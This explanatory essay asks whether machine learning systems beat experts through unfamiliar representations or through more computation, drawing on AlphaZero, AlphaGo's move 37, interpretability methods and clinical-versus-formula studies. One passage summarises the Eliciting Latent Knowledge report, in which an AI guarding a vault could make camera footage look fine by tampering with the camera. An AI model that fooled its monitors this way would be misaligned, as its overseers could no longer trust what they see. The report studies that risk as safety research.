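# Why machine learning systems outperform human experts: unfamiliar representations or more computation

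## The two explanations and the tests that can separate them

Machine learning systems are programs that learn a skill from data or practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some now outperform the best human experts at board games, certain kinds of medical image reading, some forecasting and a growing share of mathematics. Researchers offer two main explanations, and the difference between them is easiest to see in chess.

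AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Given only the rules, it started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship. Chess programs had surpassed the human world champion two decades earlier, so a grandmaster has no realistic chance against AlphaZero.

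AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the result. The parts that produce these outputs are called the policy network and the value network, and they share all but their last layers. The search examines possible continuations before a move is chosen. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out lines from the current position, runs the new positions through the network, and returns more often to moves that have done well so far. It then chooses a move based on how often it visited each one. When AlphaZero finds a move that a grandmaster missed, either its network detects something in the position that the grandmaster does not, or the program examined more positions.

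According to the *representation account*, a model outperforms experts because it encodes the problem in features or concepts that they lack or cannot readily interpret. A representation is the pattern of internal numbers, or activations, by which a network encodes an input. According to the *computation account*, a model outperforms experts because it performs more calculation, during training or when making a decision, on material that they could in principle understand.

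Which explanation looks better can depend on the opponent. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, and they credit AlphaZero's network with steering the search towards the most promising lines. AlphaZero therefore did not beat Stockfish by examining more positions, but it might beat a person that way, since at that rate it examines 4.8 million positions in a minute.

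Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, list three possible origins of superhuman ability: raw computational power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. The first matches the computation explanation and the third matches the representation explanation, but the second does not fit neatly into either. For example, a program might consider material, king safety and space, as any strong player does, but give space far more weight. A grandmaster knows all the features it uses but may still be unable to follow its choices. Schut and colleagues group this case with missing knowledge. They also point out that any description of a concept in words will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to existing ideas. A new concept may therefore look like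 a recombination of old ones only because it has been put into words.

### What counts as computation

People use "compute" for at least three quantities, and an argument about one often slides into an argument about another.

Training compute is the computation used to produce the network. Training AlphaZero took 700,000 steps, each of which adjusted the network using a batch of 4,096 positions. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to adjust the network.

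Answer-time compute is the computation a finished system uses to make a single decision. In chess, this is mostly search. A language model runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so writing out a long chain of reasoning also counts as answer-time compute.

A network also calculates within a single forward pass, so switching off the search does not remove all calculation. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network, with no outside search and no written reasoning, and the network's design fixes how much computation it involves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a trunk of 20 layers with 16,384 activations at the end of each. The basic operation in these layers combines only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's long diagonal.

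Training can also turn one kind of compute into another. AlphaZero's training minimises

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of a game, v the network's estimate of it, π the proportions in which the search favoured the moves, p the network's own move probabilities, and θ the network's adjustable numbers (the last term keeps these small). The middle term pushes p towards π. In other words, the network learns to propose at once what the search needed many evaluations to find. If a concept unknown to grandmasters emerges from this process, computation explains how it got there and representation explains how the network uses it now. The two accounts compete over whether the *product* of all that training is something experts already understand or could readily understand.

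### What counts as interpretable

"Interpretable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a concept is decodable, nameable or learnable. A concept is decodable if a simple statistical model can predict it from the activations, nameable if an expert can say what it is, and learnable if an expert can learn to use it, with or without a name.

McGrath and colleagues note that a reversibly encrypted image holds exactly the same information as the original, yet a person finds the original far easier to understand. Whether information can be decoded always depends on the decoder. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them, but four grandmasters still solved more puzzles after studying examples.

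A *machine-only concept* is a unit of useful knowledge that a model encodes and human experts do not yet have. The existence of such a concept would be enough to support the modest version of the representation account, that experts lack something. The stronger version, that experts could not learn the concept even with good teaching, needs separate evidence.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a given concept from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues give the bishop pair in chess as a simple example. A position is labeled 1 if the side to move still has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The researcher collects positions, half with the pair and half without, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits the probe, a weighted sum of those activations, to predict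 the label, and tests it on positions not used in the fitting. Because half the positions have the pair, guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Accuracy near 100% means that a very simple model can extract the concept from that layer.

A probe's high score needs to be compared with a baseline. McGrath and colleagues train the same probe on the raw board, because a network can only make the information in its input easier to read, not add to it. They also train probes on random targets. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a related control from language research, in which the labels are random and a probe can do well only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones (invented figures), its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its success may come from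 memorisation.

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the network *uses* the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, making the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting model. A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may encode the concept in a form too complex for a weighted sum to recover. A more basic limit for the present question is that a researcher has to specify a concept before probing for it, so successful probes can show that a network shares human concepts but can't discover one that nobody has thought of.

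### Ablation, and the Elo scale

An ablation removes or disables one component and measures the resulting loss in performance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Setting some of the model's activations to zero may remove this answer. Those activations could have carried the information that the landmark is the Colosseum, that the sentence is in English, or that it states a fact about a location, so the ablation shows that the component mattered but not which information it carried. Zero is also an arbitrary value, so some researchers substitute the component's average activation.

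The same method works on a larger scale. Researchers can disable AlphaZero's search, let the network choose moves alone, and see how much weaker it plays. They usually state the loss in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference d between two players gives the stronger one's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 75 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1875)), or about 0.61. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, gives 0.68 for the same lead, but the formula requires a lead of about 130 points to produce that score. Silver and colleagues caution that rating differences in chess are compressed because strong players draw so often.

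The performance lost when a component is ablated may not equal that component's share of the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two toy circuits. In one, the output needs both A and B, so disrupting either destroys it and each appears responsible for the whole output. In the other, either A or B is enough, so disrupting just one changes nothing and neither appears to contribute. A network and its search could resemble the first circuit. If AlphaZero played badly without search and also badly without a trained network, the two losses could add up to more than its whole advantage.

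Real networks also contain something like the second circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on backup components, which become active when researchers disable the usual one. In one study, the backups compensated for about 70% of the usual component's effect, so ablation would measure only the remaining 30%.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces selected activations with those from another input to test whether they cause the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with three forward passes. The first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations; the model answers "Paris". The second runs "The Colosseum is in", and the model answers "Rome". The third runs the Colosseum sentence again but overwrites the activation at one layer and one word position with the stored one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was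 sufficient to produce the change. A chess version could use two positions that differ by a single pawn.

Activation patching is more precise than ablation because it leaves unchanged everything the two inputs share. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore it. To test whether they are *necessary* to maintain it, researchers replace them with activations from the run without the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

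Patching is precise, but it detects only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a sentence about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them can locate the parts of the network that handle Merkel and Biden, but will miss any part that registers only that the answer should be a country. The results also may not hold for other kinds of input. Patching can show that a network relies on some internal state, which a probe cannot, but it does not by itself show whether an expert would recognise what that state encodes.

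### Distillation and teaching

In distillation, researchers train one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a chess engine examines a million continuations in each of many positions and records its preferred move. Researchers then train a student network to predict that move in one forward pass. If the teacher supplies probabilities π_t instead of a single move, they can fit the student's probabilities π_s by minimising the sum of π_t log(π_t/π_s) over the possible moves, which is zero when the two agree exactly. They judge the student by how often it chooses the same move as the teacher in positions it never trained on.

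A student model that performs well shows that the decision does not require explicit search once training is over, though its performance still depends on the computation used in the teacher's searches and the student's training. The student may have learned a concept, it may calculate a few moves ahead inside the forward pass, or it may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but for a reason other than the one being studied. A poor result proves little, since the student may just be too small.

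A teaching experiment puts a human expert in the student's place. The expert attempts a set of problems, studies the machine's solutions to them, and then attempts new problems that call for the same idea. If a player solves 10 of 40 problems beforehand and 20 of 40 afterwards, the improvement suggests that some usable knowledge was transferred, because the player's brain has not become faster in between, and Schut and colleagues (in their 2023 version) state that computational capacity cannot be transferred. But the second set may have been easier, or the player may have learned only to expect strange moves in this experiment. A comparison group that studies unrelated positions would help to rule out these explanations. If the player does not improve, the concept may be one that humans cannot learn, or 40 examples may have been too few.

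### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The human and the machine should receive the same *input*. AlphaZero's network receives the current position and the seven before it, all of which a player at the board also knows. Inputs are harder to match in other fields. Doctors normally use a patient's history when they read a scan, but a model trained only on scans does not, so a test that withholds the history from both may understate how well the doctor performs in a clinic.

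Giving people and AI systems the same amount of *time* does not mean they do the same amount of computation. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems and people design experiments, gave its human experts fixed budgets of computing and clock time, plus an AI model to write their code. It barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, which is reasonable given how much a model learns during training.

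The *outcome scored* must be one that both sides were pursuing. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero looks for the best move against a perfect opponent and has no reason to win quickly. Grandmasters play against people under time pressure, so they often simplify when ahead and may complicate a drawn position in the hope of a mistake. If players are scored on agreement with AlphaZero's move, some sensible human decisions will count as errors.

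Last, "human experts" can refer to people with very different levels of expertise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI's. *TasteVal* recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human score. If it had used the average score instead, the same AI results would have compared at least as well with the human score, and usually better.

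## How each explanation is argued

### The case for unfamiliar representations

The argument for unfamiliar representations begins with the fact that some systems learn without human examples. AlphaZero trained without human games, so nothing in its training rewarded it for using human chess concepts. Grandmasters get their concepts from teachers, books and other people's games, and those concepts suit a brain that can examine only a few continuations. Other concepts might be more useful to a network that trains on billions of positions.

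Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. They criticize interpretability research for mostly trying to fit the machine's knowledge into the overlap, and they look for what the machine knows outside it. Their explanation for why AlphaZero plays differently is fairly modest, though. They guess that it combines chess concepts more freely than human players do because it never learned their habits about which concepts matter in which positions.

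Experts' reactions also seem to support the representation account, but they only show that the systems' moves depart from human habit. Analysts who studied AlphaZero's games by hand noticed how readily it attacks on the flanks, with moves such as pushing the pawn in front of a rook. A speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture says that a famous Go move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program, "goes against all conventional teaching". Long calculation also produces strange moves, such as a queen sacrifice that can look absurd until someone demonstrates the forced checkmate.

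The absence of human training data is also weaker evidence for unfamiliar representations than it seems. A network and a grandmaster face the same board and rules, and an exposed king is a problem for both, so they have reason to share concepts. McGrath and colleagues did find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned without human games. The argument hardly applies to language models, which learn from human writing.

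### Incomprehensible in principle

Yampolskiy (2019) makes a much stronger claim in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent systems will make both unexplainable and incomprehensible decisions. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could fully understand any completely accurate explanation of it. He accepts that narrow programs in simple domains, such as tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable.

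One of his examples is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. Listing every fact and every weight in the network would give an accurate but useless explanation. Naming only the two most important facts would be readable but wrong, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy generalises this with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones (including the empty string), so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If we encode each decision as a string, together with the model and data behind it, some of these strings may have no shorter complete description.

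The counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that the decisions of a chess program or a scan reader are among them. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because a network that does well on positions it never trained on must have found regularities, which make compression possible. The compressed version could still be far too long for a person to read.

An explanation can be too long for people to follow or too difficult for them to understand, and these obstacles support different accounts. Yampolskiy imagines a chess system that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A similar proof could run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to survey, but every step would be an ordinary chess move, which fits the computation account. The representation account depends on his other claim, that some concepts are beyond human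 intelligence however short the explanation. He supports this mainly with analogies, such as the difficulty of explaining quantum physics to a small child, and with a suggestion that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. IQ tests rank people against one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require a score that no person has.

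Human experts also fail Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy. He notes that people cannot explain how they recognise faces, and he takes this as a sign that the problem affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, a radiologist's diagnosis is unexplainable too, and unexplainability can't be the source of the machine's advantage.

An expert who can't reconstruct a whole decision may still be able to learn the useful idea in it. Only a concept that nobody could learn, rather than one that nobody has learned yet, would prove Yampolskiy right. Schut and colleagues conclude from their work with grandmasters that AlphaZero's knowledge may extend beyond what people know but still be learnable by them.

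### Does accuracy require opacity?

A more modest argument is that if accurate models have to be hard to explain, experts probably can't follow a model that outperforms them. Yampolskiy quotes earlier work according to which the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks, are usually hard to explain, while easily explained ones, such as linear regression, are usually less accurate.

However, the quoted claim is about what happens "often" and "usually" across families of models, so it doesn't establish whether a particular problem needs an opaque model. To find out, a researcher would have to build the best readable model they could for that problem and compare it with the opaque one on new cases. If the readable model did equally well, opacity would have contributed nothing to the other model's accuracy.

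A network can also be opaque without using unfamiliar concepts. The mortgage network might use income, debt and 98 other facts that any loan officer understands, but combine them in a formula too long to hold in mind. A loan officer couldn't follow its decisions even though it would contain no new concept for them to learn.

### The case for computation

The best-known argument for computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival approach eventually overtakes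 theirs by scaling up search or learning. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, in Go about 20 years later, in speech recognition and in computer vision.

Sutton's chess example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. Sutton notes that learning played no big part in it. Schut and colleagues say that early engines in general relied on human chess knowledge and owed their superhuman strength to the number of variations they could consider. Deep Blue is therefore good evidence that a program can beat the best human player without any concept that people lack.

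Deep Blue's record is weaker evidence about systems that learn. AlphaZero examined 2,500 times fewer positions a second than Deep Blue and still beat a far more modern engine. Positions per second is a poor measure of computation, though. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, reports that evaluating a position with its networks took several orders of magnitude more computation than with traditional methods. Still, AlphaZero did something with each position that Deep Blue did not, and Deep Blue's record can't show whether a grandmaster would recognise it.

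*The Bitter Lesson* also compares ways of building programs, rather than programs with human experts, and the losers in Sutton's history are mostly other programs and the researchers who wrote them. Sutton counts learning, like search, as a way of using computation, so a network that had learned concepts unknown to people would fit his thesis just as well as one that only calculates. In places he sounds closer to the representation account, as when he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants programs to discover that complexity for themselves.

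Any judgement a network makes could be unpacked into a long series of simple steps, as a defender of the computation account might reply. But this doesn't support the account, mainly because steps that would give the same answer aren't necessarily the ones the network performs. Yampolskiy also points out that any neural network can in principle be converted into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read but not understand.

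Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo's value network with rollouts, in which a program plays a position out to the end many times and averages the results. A single evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts played by a strong policy network, using 15,000 times less computation. Someone could describe the network's estimate as the average result if strong players finished the game 100 times, but the network used too little computation to have played those games. It may perform some shorter calculation, or it may recognise features that tend to go with winning. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it does.

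### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators and Lee. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

That figure presumably came from the policy network that AlphaGo's developers had trained to predict human moves. Silver and colleagues trained the published version on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's move correctly in 57% of new positions. Nobody can check a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one position, so the figure is best taken as a sign that the move was very unusual.

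AlphaGo used these probabilities to guide its search. In each simulated line, it chose the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) ∝ P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Here P is the move's probability from the human-trained network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. Each evaluation mixed the value network's estimate with the result of one quick rollout. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

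Suppose that the version in Seoul kept this rule and that a conventional alternative had a probability of 30% (an invented figure). Before the search tried either move, the conventional move's bonus would be 3,000 times as large as move 37's. The search would have to try the conventional move 2,999 times before its bonus fell to that of the untried move 37. If the two moves had equal values of Q, the search would try the conventional one about 3,000 times as often. Move 37 could become the most tried move only if its Q was higher. Bailey also argues, in the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

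The search therefore led AlphaGo to a move that the network considered unlikely for a human, which supports the computation account. AlphaGo examined continuations that a human player would probably have dismissed along with the move. But Q also depends on the value network, which learned from games AlphaGo played against itself and may have rated the position highly as soon as the search reached it. In that case, AlphaGo had already learned something about Go that people didn't know, and the search only allowed it to use that knowledge. Schut and colleagues likewise cite the move as an example of knowledge unique to a machine. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a page about the project, Lee recalls that he thought of the program as a machine that calculated probabilities until the move convinced him that it was creative.

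The 1 in 10,000 figure can't be used to choose between these readings, because it describes only the network that imitates people. A better test would be to run the value network once on the position after move 37 and compare its estimate with the average after the full search. If the first estimate was already high, the choice was mostly due to the value network, but if the estimate rose only as the search went deeper, it was mostly due to calculation. Silver and colleagues published a breakdown of this kind for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. They also report that Fan later preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played, so at least some of the program's judgements made sense to an expert in hindsight.

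People can also find improbable moves. In the fourth game Lee, who had no search program, played a move that Google rated at 1 in 10,000, the same as AlphaGo's. It was move 78, and he went on to win.

AlphaGo's developers also drew on both accounts. Fortune (January 2016) paraphrased David Silver, one of the program's lead researchers, as explaining that AlphaGo looks a few moves ahead and decides based on what it has learned from previous games.

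### Better inference or a different model of the world

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) separates the two accounts more cleanly than any real game does. It is a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, on how to get an AI model to tell its users facts that it has worked out but they can't see. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. The danger is that the video may look fine because someone has tampered with the camera.

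For simplicity, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the system's understanding of the world as a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage on a wire is, with rules for how the probabilities of each variable's values depend on other variables. Inference means fixing the variables someone has observed and working out how likely the various values of the rest are. The people who watch the video have a Bayes net of their own, and a machine could outperform them either by using a different net or by doing more computation for inference in the same one.

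A machine could also do better inference in the same net that a human uses. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to tamper with the camera. A human observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A machine that checked all 100 would catch the tampering without using any idea that the observer lacked. This is the pure computation account, and the advantage it describes can be huge. Christiano and colleagues note that if one person encrypts a text, another person with exactly the same understanding of the world could need an exponentially long time to decrypt it.

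In the representation account, the machine uses a different net from the human one. For example, an attack might exploit a fact about transistors, based on physics that nobody understands, to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. No amount of inference in the human net would reveal the attack, because that net lacks the relevant variables.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that whether people could add the missing variables to their own net may depend on how much effort and computation this would take. The machine acquires its net by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. People extend theirs by what the report calls "doing science": reading, arguing and running experiments. There is no particular reason why the same knowledge should be equally easy to acquire by both methods. A model that could explain *why*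 a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. A simple division into learnable and unlearnable concepts therefore leaves out concepts that people could learn in principle but that would take too many resources to teach.

In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the best net has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people don't know how to use it to answer questions about either. Even then, they think people who could inspect the finished net might come to understand it much faster than people could have discovered it.

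These cases are hypothetical. The report looks for any possible situation in which a proposed training strategy would fail, so its examples don't have to be likely. It reaches no conclusion about real networks. It says that large language models may work mostly with human concepts, and that some of their thinking may also be alien and have no short explanation.

### How both accounts can be true

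The vault example gives the machine either more inference or a better net, but a real system can have both, and computation during training can produce the better net. AlphaGo's value network is an example. When Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, it mostly memorised who had won. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had AlphaGo generate 30 million positions, each from a separate game against itself. After the network trained on these, its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

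Computation paid for the millions of extra games, and the result was a network that could judge unfamiliar positions.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for each test. The teaching test is ambiguous when experts fail to learn from a machine, because its concepts may be beyond them, or it may rely on a great deal of calculation and have no concept for them to learn.

| Test | Representation account | Computation account |
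|---|---|---|
| Probes for known concepts | Known concepts account for only part of the network's judgements | Known concepts, suitably combined, account for nearly all of them |
| Removing the search | The network alone still beats experts | Performance falls to expert level or below if the advantage comes from answer-time compute; it may hold up if the advantage comes from training compute |
| Activation patching | Changing activations that experts cannot interpret changes the decision | The activations that change the decision encode familiar features or steps of a calculation |
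| Distillation into a network without search | The student matches its teacher on new problems | The student falls short where the answer depends on long calculation, unless training has built a shorter method into it |
| Teaching experts | Experts improve on new problems if they can learn the concept, and fail to if they cannot | Experts can follow each solution but improve little on new problems |

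## Applying a simple rule consistently

A model can beat experts using inputs the experts know well and almost no calculation. Psychologists showed this decades before AlphaGo by comparing professionals' predictions with those from formulas that anyone could work out on paper.

### Clinicians against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways to turn the same facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed the existing comparisons of the two methods, only about 20, in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Slitting the Decision Maker's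 Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the formula did as well as or better than the clinical method in every comparison.

A later meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) found a more modest advantage. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. This lead is clearly smaller than that of chess programs over grandmasters. But even a small lead needs an explanation, because it isn't obvious how a formula that only adds up a few test scores could beat a trained clinician at all.

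### A model of the clinician

Goldberg (1970) argued in *Man Versus Model of Man* that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they may rate the same case differently on different days. These random swings can only make their ratings less accurate. If a researcher could isolate a clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence, applying it consistently might give better predictions than the clinician does.

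Goldberg tested this with 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients, all diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The psychologists rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced the psychologist's own ratings and did not use the patients' diagnoses.

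The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical model of a psychologist had a correlation of 0.31, and 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they imitated. Goldberg also built models from a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, to check that the models had not gained from being tested on the cases used to build them. The models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

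Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked even better, with a correlation of 0.35. A linear model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the random variation, so a model had little left to remove. This supports Goldberg's explanation, because the average improved on the individual psychologists without a formula for weighing the scores.

### How much inconsistency costs

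The *lens model equation*, which Goldberg took from earlier research on judgement, divides a judge's accuracy into parts. It uses two linear models with the same inputs, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts what the judge will say:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear model of them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from a weighted sum of the inputs.
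- Rs is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the linear model of the judge. It measures how consistently the judge follows a weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high when the judge weights the inputs in roughly the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two models. It is positive when the judge picks up something valid that both models miss, such as a telling combination of inputs or a fact that nobody recorded.

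Replacing the judge with the model of the judge makes Rs equal to 1. The second term then disappears, and accuracy becomes G·Re.

A hypothetical expert with Re = 0.8, G = 0.9, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The model of the expert reaches 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the best linear model reaches 0.80. Of the 0.296 gap between the expert and the best model, 0.216 is due to inconsistency and 0.08 to wrong weights. To match their own model, the expert would need a C of about 0.50, so their departures from their usual rule would have to be very well informed.

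In Goldberg's real data, by contrast, the best linear model of the diagnoses reached 0.46, which was 0.18 above the typical psychologist. Modelling the psychologist recovered only 0.03 of this gap, and the other 0.15 came from wrong weights. The gain was small because perfect consistency added about 0.07, but the models also lost about 0.05 of valid judgement that a weighted sum couldn't capture (average G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77, C = 0.08).

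Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that they had to read a profile as a whole pattern and that adding up single scores would work badly. The positive C suggests that they saw a little more in the profiles than the linear models could. The experts in this study therefore had a richer way of reading the evidence than the models had, but most of them still did worse.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged the same quantities over 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. Mean accuracy was 0.55 for the judges, 0.64 for the models of those judges, and 0.79 for the best linear models. Replacing judges with their own models closed a little over a third of the gap between the judges and the best linear models. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts followed their own rules more consistently than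 novices but were not significantly more accurate.

Most of these tasks were laboratory experiments, and the models' accuracy was estimated from the equation rather than tested on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier summaries of this research for not correcting for measurement error and other flaws in study design.

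A low Rs doesn't prove that a judge is inconsistent, either. A psychologist who always looked for a certain combination of two scores would have a lower Rs despite applying the same rule every time. A more direct test is to show judges the same case twice. Goldberg reports that, for many common clinical decisions, a linear model predicts a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own reliability allows. If so, most of the model's errors come from the judge's inconsistency.

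### Crude weights

Perhaps a model of an expert does well because it preserves the expert's sense of how much each input matters. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this idea. For each task, Dawes and Corrigan put all the inputs on a common scale and built 10,000 linear models with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each input, so that high grades, for example, would always count in a student's favour.

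The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five tasks. The judges were clinical psychologists in the first task, graduate students in the second and third, a university admissions committee in the fourth, and experimental subjects in the last.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
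| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights beat both in every task. The last column overstates the accuracy of the best weights, because the researchers calculated them from the same cases they were predicting. When they tested fitted weights on new cases, the correlations for the three student tasks fell to 0.57, 0.57 and 0.38, all below those for equal weights. Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only in the psychiatric task.

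The comparison with the admissions committee is the weakest of the five. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year. Also, the university had already admitted all 111.

Crude weights work because different weights often produce similar predictions. Suppose X and Y are two uncorrelated inputs with the same spread. One rule predicts with X + 2Y, giving Y twice the weight of X, and another does the reverse with 2X + Y. Their predictions still have a correlation of (2 + 2)/5 = 0.80. The correlation is even higher if X and Y tend to rise together.

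A weighted sum can approximate even a rule that multiplies its inputs together. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying the figure's size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A sum that weighted the three inputs equally still reached 0.97.

Dawes also discusses an apparent exception. In a study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and linear models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. But the ratio of assets to liabilities, which loan officers know well and can calculate with one division, classified 80% of the firms correctly on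 its own.

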